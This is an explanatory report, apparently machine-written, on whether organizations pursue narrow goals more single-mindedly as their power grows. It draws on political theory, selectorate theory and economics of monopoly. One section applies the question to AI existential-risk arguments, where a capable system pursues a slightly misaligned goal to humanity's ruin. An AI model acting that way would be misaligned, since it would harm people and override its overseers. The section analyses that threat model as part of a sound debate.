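# Do Human Organizations Pursue Narrow Goals More Single-Mindedly as Their Power Grows?

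## The question and what would count as evidence

Sociologists define an organization as a group of people with explicit procedures for coordinating their work toward some objective. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, lists factories, unions, government bureaus, political parties, armies and hospitals as examples. Nearly all of these organizations stop well short of pursuing their objective by every available means. Drug companies want profit, but few burn down a competitor's laboratory. Police forces want convictions, but they let many suspects go. There is more than one explanation for this restraint, and the explanations imply different things about what the same organizations would do with more power.

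Two imaginary drug companies are each the only seller of a treatment for some rare disease. Both charge $1,000 a course, though patients would pay $4,000. The first company's owners think it wrong to charge the sick more. The second company's owners would charge $4,000, but they expect the government to cap the price if they try. An outsider can't tell from the prices that the owners' motives differ. The difference would show only if the government lost its power over prices, because the second company would then raise its price while the first left its price roughly where it was.

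The question is which of these companies real organizations resemble. They may hold back because rivals, laws and limited resources constrain them, in which case more power should make them more single-minded. If they hold back because of what their members care about, more power should change little. Competition may also be why organizations push as hard as they do, so a company safe from it would push less hard.

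### Terms

This report defines power as the ability of an organization, or of those who run it, to get what it wants despite resistance. This is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition, quoted on the website Social Theory Applied, of power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will against resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Success alone is poor evidence of power. *Power and Luck* (2012) sets out Brian Barry's account, in which a person can get the outcome he wants because he brought it about or because it was coming anyway, which Barry calls luck. A company whose sales double in a boom may have no power. To measure its power, one has to know what would have happened if somebody had resisted.

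Single-mindedness is the degree to which an organization sacrifices everything else to one goal. Restraint means stopping short of the most effective way to advance a goal. Outside limits are things that make a goal difficult or impossible to pursue, such as rivals, laws, scarce resources and public anger. Values are what members or leaders would still care about if nobody could punish or stop them.

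Values in this sense need not be noble. In his section on goals in *Organizations*, the sociologist Charles Perrow mentions prominent early American business owners who refused to expand past a certain point because a larger business would have taken too much of their time and the one they had already paid well enough. Their restraint came from within, because they valued their free time.

Slack is what an organization holds beyond what it needs to survive. Suzuki quotes the original definition by Richard Cyert and James March (1963), which is the gap between an organization's resources and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. According to Perrow, slack encourages an organization to pursue a variety of goals that it would cut back in leaner times. Slack and power often occur together, but an organization can have either without the other. For example, a charity with a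 huge endowment may be unable to make anyone obey it, and a ministry with no money to spare can still have police to enforce its decisions.

Whether an organization's restraint comes from its values or from outside limits depends on whose point of view we take. *The Grammar of Social Power*, a philosophical article, analyses power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people despite the resistance of others. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot. If they refuse, the general has run into an outside limit, but the army as a whole has shown restraint because of its members' values. Any claim that an organization "held back" therefore has to specify whether its leaders did, or only the people they depend on.

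### Devotion, reach and harm

People who argue about ruthless organizations often conflate how single-mindedly an organization pursues its goal, how far that pursuit reaches, and how much damage it does. An organization can be extremely single-minded and still affect hardly anyone. Perrow's example is the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, the American campaign against alcohol. After Prohibition's brief success ended in defeat, the union chose not to return to broader welfare work. Perrow, writing in the 1960s, thought it was dying because its members put ideological purity above growth and even survival. Their single-mindedness did very little harm to the rest of the country.

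An organization can do more harm as it grows without pursuing its goals any more single-mindedly. Suppose a mining company runs each of its hundred mines at a quarter of the intensity that would pay best if nothing else mattered. Its effect on the world is then twenty-five times that of a rival that runs a single mine at full intensity. If the company doubles in size and runs its mines at the same intensity, it will do twice the damage. In much of what looks like evidence that power makes organizations ruthless, the harm increased because the organization got bigger.

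Single-minded organizations can do harm, but they can also do good, as when a foundation gives up everything else to end a disease.

### Whose goal

An organization is single-minded about a particular goal, and most organizations have several. Official goals, the ones in the charter or the annual report, are "purposely vague and general", in a phrase that Kerr (1975) quotes, and nobody objects to them. Kerr's example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. The goals that govern actual decisions specify where the money will come from, and fewer people like them.

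Perrow sorts goals more finely, into six kinds. Three are directed outward, toward society, the public that uses the organization's output, and investors. The three inward ones are the organization's survival and growth, the characteristics of its product, and what he calls derived goals, the uses an organization makes of power it gained while doing something else. A firm that gives up dividends and growth for years to keep a union out is pursuing a derived goal. Derived goals matter here because they suggest that an organization may put extra power into new aims without pursuing the old one more intensely.

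Leaders also have goals of their own. Robert Michels, who studied German socialist parties and unions in 1911, held that their officials came to care more about protecting the organization than about its radical program, and gave up the program for modest reforms. Sociologists call it goal displacement when another goal, often the organization's own survival, replaces the official one. The parties Michels described became less single-minded about revolution, though they may have become more single-minded about survival.

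How an observer defines an organization's goal can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis at first worked only on polio and later took up other diseases. Perrow points out that one observer can call this a change of goal, while another can say that the goal was always medical research, or keeping the foundation alive, or keeping its executives in prestigious positions, and that only the means changed. There seems to be no neutral way to choose between these descriptions, so the best an investigator can do is name the goal first and stick to it.

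### A small model

Some arithmetic makes the rival predictions exact. The numbers are an illustration; nobody has measured them.

An organization picks an intensity x, which stands for how hard it pushes its goal. Pushing brings a gain of 10x. It also costs v·x² in other things the organization values, and p·x² in penalties from outside. The squares mean that the first steps are cheap and later steps cost more and more. Altogether the organization gets

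10x − (v + p)x²

This total is highest where a little more intensity would add exactly as much cost as gain, which happens when 10 = 2(v + p)x. So the organization chooses

x = 10 / (2(v + p))

Suppose the callous drug company has v = 5 and p = 15, and the scrupulous one has v = 15 and p = 5. The sum is 20 in both cases, so both choose x = 0.25. A complete fanatic with v = 0 and p = 20 would also choose 0.25, as would a saint with v = 20 whom nobody threatens (p = 0). An observer can therefore infer v + p from a company's behavior, but not v or p separately.

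Now remove the penalties. The callous company goes to 10/10 = 1.0, four times its former intensity. The scrupulous company goes to 10/30, or about 0.33. (The saint stays at 0.25, and the fanatic has no stopping point at all.)

Competition can also enter the model as a minimum intensity. Suppose rivals drive out any firm whose intensity, x, falls below 0.6. Both companies would prefer 0.25, but they must choose 0.6 or shut down. Their total is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 at 0.6, compared with 1.25 at 0.25, so they will stay open only if shutting down would leave them with less than −1.2. If the rivals disappear but the penalties remain, x falls from 0.6 to 0.25.

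| What disappears | Callous company (v = 5, p = 15) | Scrupulous company (v = 15, p = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties (no rivals before or after) | 0.25 → 1.0 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
| Rivals (penalties stay) | 0.6 → 0.25 | 0.6 → 0.25 |
| Rivals and penalties together | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.33 |

There are three predictions to test. If restraint comes mainly from outside, intensity should jump when an organization becomes more powerful. If it comes mainly from the people inside, intensity should barely rise. If competition drives organizations to extremes, intensity should fall once they no longer face it.

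When an organization escapes its rivals and regulators at the same time, as in the bottom row, a scrupulous company relaxes and a callous one gets worse. An average over many companies might therefore show no effect, so we need to know which constraints each company escaped, not just that it gained power.

The model also makes the large assumption that v stays fixed. If winning power wears down people's scruples, so that v drops from 15 to 5 just as the penalties vanish, the scrupulous company ends up at 1.0 too. An outside observer who sees only a single jump in intensity therefore cannot tell whether an organization stopped caring or never cared.

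### Why history is hard evidence

The values of v and p are not given for real organizations. The evidence has to come from cases in which somebody's power changed, and the historical record is a bad sample of those cases.

People who study powerful organizations will think of notorious ones, such as Standard Oil or Stalin's secret police, before they think of a monopoly that charged a fair price for sixty years. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how choosing cases this way can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept labor under control, and had concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1 (free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under government control,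 strikes almost absent, or very severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, the score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a broad sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

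Geddes cautioned that a simple two-variable test cannot disprove the theory, since other factors might be masking a real effect. But the original argument had no support left, because plenty of slow-growing countries that nobody had looked at repressed labor just as much. Likewise, a list of ruthless organizations, all of them powerful, is no evidence that power made them ruthless until someone has also counted the powerful organizations that behaved decently. People can also dispute which organizations belong on the full list. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on this bias in case studies, traces many of the disagreements about the bias to the question of the right frame of comparison.

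A fair list would still depend on historians. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, observed that accounts of most periods differ in substance and in their implicit theories, and that social scientists had given almost no thought to how they choose among them. Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* adds that the surviving records are incomplete and almost certainly unrepresentative. These problems are worse for questions about motive than for questions about grain prices, and a writer who believes that power corrupts can usually find a biography that supports that belief.

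Another difficulty is that ruthless people and organizations may be more likely to gain power in the first place. Psychologists face the same problem with individuals, which the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) presents as whether power makes normal people dishonest or whether bad people rise in competitive societies. For example, if 20 out of 100 organizations are ruthless, and half of the ruthless ones but only a tenth of the rest become powerful, then 10 ruthless and 8 decent organizations end up at the top. More than half of the powerful organizations would be ruthless, compared with a fifth of all organizations, even though power had changed none of them.

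In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler based a theory of civilization on this kind of selection. He argued that when societies compete with no authority above them, those whose way of life gives them too little power disappear, however humane they are. In a chapter reprinted by OpEdNews, he says a threatened tribe can be destroyed, be absorbed by the conqueror, withdraw, or imitate the enemy. Each outcome spreads the ways of power. On this theory, the organizations now at the top have survived a long process of selection. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, by Waldner and Smith, shows for countries that even data on every existing case are biased if the factor under study also helped determine which cases survived. Similarly, a register of all existing companies leaves out those that failed because they were too gentle.

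There is direct evidence that such selection happens, at least for honesty. Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, ran plagiarism-detection software over more than half a million Chinese graduate dissertations and linked the results to career records. Among public officials, 19% had copied more than 15% of their dissertation, the usual official cutoff for a degree, compared with 14% in the private sector. Officials above the cutoff were also promoted 10–15% faster, and seniority, experience and education did not explain the gap. In India, Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, however, an earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite found that more honest people were drawn to public service. The direction of selection therefore varies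 by country, so there's no single correction to apply. Dishonesty is also a different trait from single-mindedness, since someone who cheats may not be devoted to any goal.

Finally, power rarely changes alone. A company that wins a monopoly usually gets richer in the same years, hires different managers and makes friends in government. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Haiti is poor and the Dominican Republic relatively prosperous. They share the island of Hispaniola, which makes the comparison promising, but they differ in more than politics. *Tests in Time* (Currie, 2010), a review of a book of such comparisons, describes several other differences: the Dominican side is wetter, France brought far more slaves to Haiti than Spain did next door and shipped out its timber, and the two populations ended up speaking different languages. We can't tell from the comparison which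 of these mattered most.

### What a natural experiment adds

The best remedy is to look for a natural experiment, an event that changed the power of some organizations and not others for reasons unrelated to how ruthless they were. The organizations did not choose the event, so those it affected were not selected for ambition. Because the event has a date, investigators can also compare the same organization before and after it.

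A lottery is the cleanest natural experiment. *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik 2020) describes how, after Texas redraws its senate districts, each senator draws a slip of paper from a bowl to decide whether the first term lasts two years or four. Any later difference between the two groups must come from the length of the term or from chance. Few natural experiments are this clean. In 1996 Copenhagen gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administrations, and officials chose the four because they seemed representative of the city. That choice may have been as good as a lottery, but nobody can calculate each district's chance of being chosen.

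Titiunik reserves the term "natural experiment" for events in which an external factor decides who is affected and the researcher does not know the probabilities. She argues that these events differ from randomized trials in kind, not just in degree. They still improve on ordinary observation by separating the periods before and after the event more clearly, which lets researchers check whether the groups were already drifting apart. They also give an objective reason to think the groups are comparable, though no one can test that reason directly.

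History offers some good natural experiments. Currie describes a study of Germany, where French armies abolished guilds and other old institutions in the regions they invaded and left other regions alone. The invaded regions urbanized faster. After Napoleon fell, some of them restored the old institutions and then grew more slowly, apparently even more slowly than the regions the French never reached. Cases where a condition is introduced and later reversed are especially useful, because a rival explanation has to fit both changes.

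The Chinese plagiarism study contains a case closer to the present question. Courts there assign similar lawsuits to judges more or less at random, so judges don't pick their own cases. Liu and colleagues found that, in otherwise identical lawsuits, judges who had plagiarized ruled more often for well-connected litigants and drew more appeals. The judges held the same office with the same powers but differed in the kind of person they were, which is v in the model. The gap narrowed when courts streamed the trials live to the public, which looks like an effect of p. The evidence for the streaming effect is weaker, unless the streamed trials were also chosen at random. Even so, the study finds both effects in a single institution, and it would be surprising if only one of them operated in larger organizations.

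For organizations as a whole, useful evidence comes from events that remove one constraint and leave the rest in place, such as a law that shields some companies from takeover or a discovery of oil under one town but not the next. The investigator still has to work out which constraint the event removed, because the model predicts opposite results for removing rivals and removing penalties.

### Why the answer matters for AI

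Arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") often start from the claim that a very capable system with a goal even slightly different from ours would pursue it to everyone's ruin. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace ran the same argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that are not humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual. The argument would seem to imply catastrophe, yet most people regard corporations as a manageable problem. Grace considers whether corporations might be an exception because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, because they are not smart enough, or because they are not coherent enough. If one of those is the true reason, she writes, the argument about AI should include it. A reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that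 companies are the wrong test, since the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any firm.

Both sides argue from the behavior of human organizations, and how reassuring that behavior is depends on what restrains them. If the restraint comes mainly from penalties, the mildness of corporations gives no reassurance about a system strong enough to ignore penalties. If it comes mainly from the values of the people inside, then it matters whether AI trained to imitate people acquires those values, and whether AI that obeys the people in charge leaves anyone in a position to refuse an order.

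## The view that restraint is imposed from outside

On this view, organizations behave moderately because somebody would stop or punish them if they didn't. Their members may have scruples, but those explain little of this moderation. In the arithmetic of the two drug companies, this means v is small for almost everyone, and p explains most of the restraint we see. The idea is much older than the study of organizations, and its best-known statements come from writers on government.

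### Hume, Madison and Acton

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume took up a maxim of earlier political writers that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only for his private interest. Otherwise, those writers argued, a country's only security is the good will of its rulers, which they counted as no security at all. Hume accepted the maxim but did not believe that people really are knaves. He found it strange that something could be true in politics and "false in fact", and he explained this by how people behave in groups. A man who serves his party can count on its approval, so he soon learns to ignore what everyone else thinks of him. Voting makes matters worse, because a senate will act as if no member cared about the public even when self-interest sways only the majority.

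James Madison turned the same suspicion into a plan of government in *The Federalist 51*, published in a New York newspaper in February 1788. He argued that, as far as possible, officials in one branch should owe neither their appointment nor their pay to another branch, and that they should have personal motives to resist its encroachments. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Because legislatures tend to dominate republics, he wanted to split the legislature in two and strengthen the executive. He also expected a large country to hold so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress the rest. He still considered elections the main control on government, with rivalry among officials as a backup. Madison thought that people use rival interests to make up for missing "better motives" in all human affairs, "private as well as public", so he would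 presumably have expected the same in companies and charities.

Lord Acton, an English historian, wrote the most famous sentence on the subject in April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* shows that he was arguing with Mandell Creighton, whose history of the papacy he had reviewed, about how leniently historians should judge popes. He was not proposing a theory of institutions. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, and Acton pointed out that its popes had set up and run the Inquisition. Acton refused to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. He thought any presumption should go against the powerful and grow with their power, because the law could not reach them and only historians could hold them responsible.

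Acton's letter is weak evidence that power changes people. He mentions reports that Elizabeth I asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered a minister to wipe out a clan. He lists only offenders, the kind of sample Geddes warned against. Acton also wrote that great men are almost always bad even when they have influence without authority, so he seems to have believed both that bad people rise and that power makes them worse. Corruption in his sense is a fall in v, whereas Hume and Madison expected trouble from a fall in p alone.

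Creighton's reply comes closer to the view that restraint is imposed from outside. He asked whether tolerance in his own day was a moral virtue or the recognition of "an equilibrium of parties", and suspected it was usually the second. He named two freethinking contemporaries and wondered how they would treat him if in a majority.

### Testing the premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Most people who run organizations want more than they now take.
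2. Conscience, whether their own or their colleagues', is too weak to stop them.
3. Rivals, laws and scarce resources are strong enough to stop them.

If all three hold, organizations should push further when the limits weaken.

The claim about appetite is false of some people, such as the business owners Perrow described, who preferred free time to a bigger firm. The argument can still hold if there are many such people, provided that people who want more tend to replace them. But that replacement requires competition, and a contented owner whose firm has no rivals, and whom nobody can dismiss, may stay contented for life.

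The claim about conscience relies heavily on Hume's point about majorities, but majority voting exaggerates whichever motive is more common. Suppose each of a senate's 101 members independently has a 60% chance of voting selfishly. A selfish majority will then form about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it will form only about 2% of the time. Hume simply asserted that self-interest would always be more common.

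Experimental results are mixed. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect leaders who stood to gain by free riding on everyone else. The leaders generally provided the public good in full, mainly because groups elected public-spirited people and replaced those who failed to deliver. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited the other members. Markussen and Tyran (2017) also found public-spirited leaders, but voters were bad at identifying them because selfish candidates behaved well until the election was over. These results suggest that conscience restrains some leaders, but fewer than their behavior before an election would indicate.

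Hume himself supplied the hardest case for the claim that outside limits are strong enough. He wrote that the House of Commons could take any power it wanted, because it alone could grant money, the royal veto was little more than a formality, and the Lords could not stand without the Crown. He thought Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that such a body would take over the rest of the constitution, yet it had not. He explained that the Commons restrained itself because the Crown, from outside the house, could offer so many offices that most members would have lost personally by taking more power. But he added that the Crown prevailed with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house". So even his main example of restraint through self-interest needed some members who would have behaved well anyway, and he did not say how many.

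### Selectorate theory

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, the modern formal version of this view. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Leaders can provide public goods, such as national defense, which benefit everybody, or private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which benefit only their recipients.

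Each round of the model goes as follows:

1. The leader, who has a fixed budget, picks a coalition and offers it a mix of public and private goods. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend.
2. A challenger picks a coalition of his own and makes a rival offer.
3. The members of the selectorate choose between them. The leader falls only if fewer than W of her own coalition stay loyal and at least W of the challenger's coalition back him.
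4. The winner carries out the offer, and the next round begins.

Suppose a ruler can spend 100 units either on private payments to her supporters or on a public good worth 1 unit to each person. If she needs 10 supporters, private payments give each of them 10 units, so they prefer the payments. If she needs 1,000, the payments come to 0.1 units each, so they prefer the public good. Their preference switches at a coalition of 100, without any change in the ruler's character.

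The theory also predicts how much the ruler can keep for herself. A challenger can promise to spend the whole budget in his first year. After that he will rebuild his coalition from the people he likes best, and a supporter who defects to him has only a W/S chance of being among them. Supporters stay loyal to the incumbent because they fear losing later payments, so she can pay them much less than the challenger offers and keep the rest of the budget.

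A simplified version with the same 100 units shows how strong this effect can be. Let supporters value each year's payments at 90% of the previous year's, and let the ruler spend m a year on a coalition of 10. Each supporter gets m/10 a year, which is worth m in total over an endless future. A defector gets 10 units at once and then a 10/S chance of a place in the new coalition, which is worth 9m/S. The ruler has to pay just enough to make the two equal:

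m = 10 + 9m/S

When the selectorate grows from 20 to 1,000, m falls from about 18 to about 10, because defectors become much less likely to get back in.

The loyalty disappears when the coalition is large enough for the ruler to rely on the public good to reward supporters. Defectors will enjoy that good whether or not the new ruler keeps them in the coalition, so they have nothing to fear from switching sides. If half the money buys half the good, the incumbent has to match the challenger's offer in full.

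| Coalition | Selectorate | What the ruler buys | Spends | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Private payments | 18 | 82 |
| 10 | 1,000 | Private payments | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Public good | 100 | 0 |

In the full model, leaders usually provide a mixture, so the contrast is less stark. The same reasoning could apply to a chief executive who needs six votes on a board and can win them with generous fees.

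A companion article, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), concluded that civic-mindedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good policy. One of its examples is Leopold II, who was a reformer in Belgium and a murderous ruler in the Congo during the same years. The article also compared how long leaders last. Among leaders with small coalitions, those whose countries had thriving black markets had a 10% chance of surviving in office for 19 years, while those who delivered peace and fast growth had the same chance of surviving for 13.5 years. Among leaders with large coalitions, the equivalent figures were 8 years for those with thriving black markets and 12.5 for those who delivered peace and growth. These figures fit the theory, although a thriving black market might be a result of long rule as easily as a cause of it.

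The statistical support is less secure than the logic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, examined the tests in the 2003 book. Coalition size and democracy tend to go together, so a fair test has to separate their effects. The book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size did not predict, which attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. In the original analysis, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition was associated with an increase in government spending of about 2.3 percentage points of GDP. When Clarke and Stone's 2006 draft controlled for democracy and income directly, the same move was associated with a decrease of about 4.5 points. Most of the book's other important findings also failed.

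In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. That is a strong result, but it depends on a crude measure. The original index of coalition size gives a country one point for each of four features, such as a nonmilitary government, rather than counting the coalition's members.

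A more basic objection is that supporters differ in what they want. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, compared East Asian governments that all depended on small coalitions. Taiwan and South Korea grew rapidly under authoritarian rule, as did China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986, while North Korea fell into famine. The standard measures show no change in coalition size that could explain why growth took off in China and Vietnam. Hanson and Gallagher attribute the differences to coalition members' preferences, which the theory assumes are identical. If they are right, the outside limits on a leader consist partly of other people's values, as with the general whose soldiers refuse to shoot.

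### States with no authority above them

States are a useful test of this view because no government stands above them. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist scholar of international relations, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that the resulting insecurity drives great powers to seek as much power as they can get. According to a review in *America* (2002), he held that all states want global hegemony but settle for dominating their own region because it is so hard to conquer territory across oceans.

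Mearsheimer's account goes further than the older realism of Kenneth Waltz. Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power* that Waltz thought states seek security and that the international system tends toward equilibrium, because a state that reaches for supremacy provokes others to resist it. If some new technology made oceans easy to cross, the strongest state would try to dominate the whole world on Mearsheimer's account, but on Waltz's it would still worry about the alliance it would face.

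Rosecrance (2011), in *War and Peace*, objected that states sometimes leave unused "capabilities which they clearly possess", and looked for explanations in alignments, democracy, ideology and economic ties. Canada is a plausible example. No ocean separates it from the United States, which has had the means to conquer it for more than a century. Mearsheimer could answer that a dominant state gains little by annexing a neighbor that poses no threat. That may well be true, but it makes his theory harder to test, since almost any restraint can be described as a decision that conquest was not worthwhile.

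G. John Ikenberry offered a different explanation in *After Victory*, also from 2001. He argued that the states left strongest by a great war often bind themselves through alliances and international institutions. Weaker states then have less reason to fear them and more reason to cooperate, and the arrangements may keep serving the leading state after its advantage shrinks. His most successful case is the United States after 1945, which for a few years was the only country with nuclear weapons.

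This restraint is strategic, so it still depends on outside limits, namely other states' ability to withhold cooperation and the leading state's expectation of decline. But Ikenberry's account predicts restraint at the height of a state's power, when a simpler version of the view would predict the least. It also implies that a state that needed nobody's cooperation and never expected to decline would have no strategic reason to bind itself.

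### Serving oneself and serving the goal

The main objection is that removing outside limits need not make an organization more single-minded, even if those limits explain most restraint. The view predicts that unchecked leaders will serve themselves. The ruler with 10 supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 keeps 90 units out of 100, but the theory doesn't predict how she will use them. She may build a palace or save the money for a crisis. If the state's official goal is the welfare of its people, she is pursuing it less than the ruler who needs 1,000 supporters. Dependence on many people keeps the state working toward its official goal, as competition did for the drug companies.

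A related problem is that selfish members can make an organization less single-minded. In Hume's account, the House of Commons could have taken all power, but its members' private ambitions held it back. If they had cared more about the power of the Commons and less about their own careers, it might have gone much further.

Creighton blamed the Inquisition on the medieval Church's clear and definite ideal of society rather than on selfishness, and he wrote that most people approved of the result. Madison's rival interests might have restrained such a Church, but someone who assumed that everyone is a knave would not have predicted its zeal.

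The view predicts greater single-mindedness where a leader's own wishes match the official goal, as they do for an owner who keeps the profits. But a hospital director who no longer has to answer to anyone may want a larger office and a shorter week instead.

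## The view that power makes organizations less single-minded

Economists have long written about people like that hospital director, usually with a monopolist as the example. On this view, organizations pursue their official goals hard because rivals and tight budgets force them to, and they ease off once they are safe, as both drug companies did in the model when their rivals disappeared. This can happen even if nobody is good, as long as people want something besides the official goal.

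### The quiet life

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He reasoned that profit hardly changes near its peak, while finding the exact peak takes effort. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) quotes his argument at length. Suppose a monopolist's costs are $20 a unit, and it can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars. Its profit is (80 − q)q, which peaks at $1,600 when it sells 40 units. If it carelessly sells 36 units, a tenth below the best output, it still makes $1,584, only 1% less. A firm with the same costs whose rivals hold its price down to $21 can't be careless, because a 5% rise in its costs would wipe out its profit.

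Alchian and Kessel doubted that monopolists relax simply because they face little competition for customers. If a lazy owner makes less from a monopoly than somebody else could, that other person should be willing to buy it for more than it is worth to the owner. Competition to own firms would then push monopolists to maximize profit. They thought monopolists relax because they fear how the government will respond to high profits. Regulators cap the profits of utilities, and a large unregulated firm may expect an antitrust case if it looks too profitable. When a firm can't keep any more profit, it loses nothing by spending the money on thick rugs, long vacations and agreeable colleagues.

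If the government stopped monitoring monopolies, Hicks's monopolist would behave as before, while Alchian and Kessel's would pursue profit as hard as any other firm. Alchian and Kessel also expected a utility to spend less on comforts when inflation pushed its profits below the cap. Laws that protect managers from takeovers, covered in a later section, offer a more direct test of their objection to Hicks.

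The evidence Alchian and Kessel did have concerned discrimination in hiring. In a survey of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% were Jewish. Among the 74 who worked in transport, utilities, finance and similar fields, which Alchian and Kessel considered relatively monopolized, less than 18% were. They calculated that a share that low would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 tries, and argued that employers with capped profits could indulge their prejudices at little financial cost. The difference could have other explanations, such as graduates joining family businesses in other fields. But if Alchian and Kessel were right, the goals for which a firm gives up profit may be no better than profit.

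Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, tried to show how large this slackness could be. He used the term X-inefficiency for the gap between what a firm could produce with its workers and machines and what it does produce. An earlier study had estimated that eliminating monopoly pricing would raise American national income by only about a thirteenth of 1%. But when advisers from the International Labour Organization reorganized work in factories in Asia, without new capital, costs often fell by more than 25%. Some factories in Pakistan went back to their old methods after the advisers left. He also described two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart, one of which had for years produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. He thought motivation explained much of this. Where competition is light, people accept lower output in return for less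 pressure and better relations with colleagues.

These cases show that firms waste a lot, but they are weak evidence that power causes the waste. Leibenstein did not compare monopolies with similar firms that had rivals, and he admitted that his examples might not be typical. The seven Indian textile mills on his list presumably had plenty of competitors. According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, Leibenstein's article "created a firestorm of criticism," and the economist George Stigler was among the leading critics. Alchian and Kessel had already argued that a manager who gives up profit for comfort is getting what he wants, so the choice is not inefficient. That dispute matters less here, because the firm gives up some of its official goal either way.

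### Settling for enough

Hicks's monopolist could find the most profitable output but doesn't bother. Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organizations, doubted that managers could find it. He said they "satisfice," meaning they search until they find an option that meets some target and then stop.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that nobody had directly observed firms meeting the textbook condition for maximum profit, which is to set output where the last unit adds as much to cost as to revenue. He also argued that the market facts economists cited as proof fitted satisficing, or settling for a good-enough result, just as well. For example, people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and Gary Becker had shown that many decision rules besides maximizing, including irrational ones, produce this pattern because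 a higher price changes what people can afford.

Satisficing could lead managers of a powerful firm to put less effort into raising profits. Suppose managers look for savings only when their return on capital is below 8%. A firm with many rivals earns 5% and keeps looking, while a monopolist earns 15% and stops. But the monopolist's managers may get used to 15% and make it their new target, and then they will start looking again as soon as a quarter falls short of it. Simon's 1955 account of satisficing allowed targets to rise when good options were easy to find. So satisficing predicts less effort at a monopolist only if its managers' targets rise more slowly than its profits.

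Richard Cyert and James March questioned whether a firm has a goal to maximize at all. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their view that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw the firm as a coalition of people who disagree, which managers hold together with side payments, often in the form of promises about policy. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and also changes what the school is trying to do.

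Slack makes such coalitions easier to manage. Suppose the sales staff want to spend 30 on a wider range of products, the engineers want 25 for research, and the owners want 35 in dividends. With an income of 100, the firm can satisfy everyone and have 10 left over. If income falls to 70, it can't, and must decide which goal comes first. This is the clearest reason to expect scarcity to narrow an organization's goals. There is also some evidence that abundance has the opposite effect, since Leibenstein cites cases from Cyert and March's book in which firms let unit costs rise while profits were high.

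However, the argument depends on the coalition staying the same as the firm gets richer. A chief executive who becomes powerful enough to ignore the engineers and the sales staff no longer has to accommodate their goals. In selectorate theory, a ruler who needs only ten supporters can likewise ignore almost everyone else. An organization may therefore pursue more goals as it gains power over outsiders, but fewer as its leader gains power over colleagues.

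### Whether competition erodes ethics

An organization with slack can spend it on ethical conduct as well as on research and thick rugs. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) treats ethical conduct as a normal good, the economists' term for something people buy more of as their income rises.

Suppose that hiring adults instead of children adds $2 to the cost of a shirt. A protected firm that would earn $5 a shirt with child labor still earns $3 without it, and an owner with a conscience may well accept that. A firm in a competitive market would earn $1 with child labor and lose $1 without it. Its owner may have exactly the same conscience but can't afford to act on it. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from Shleifer.)

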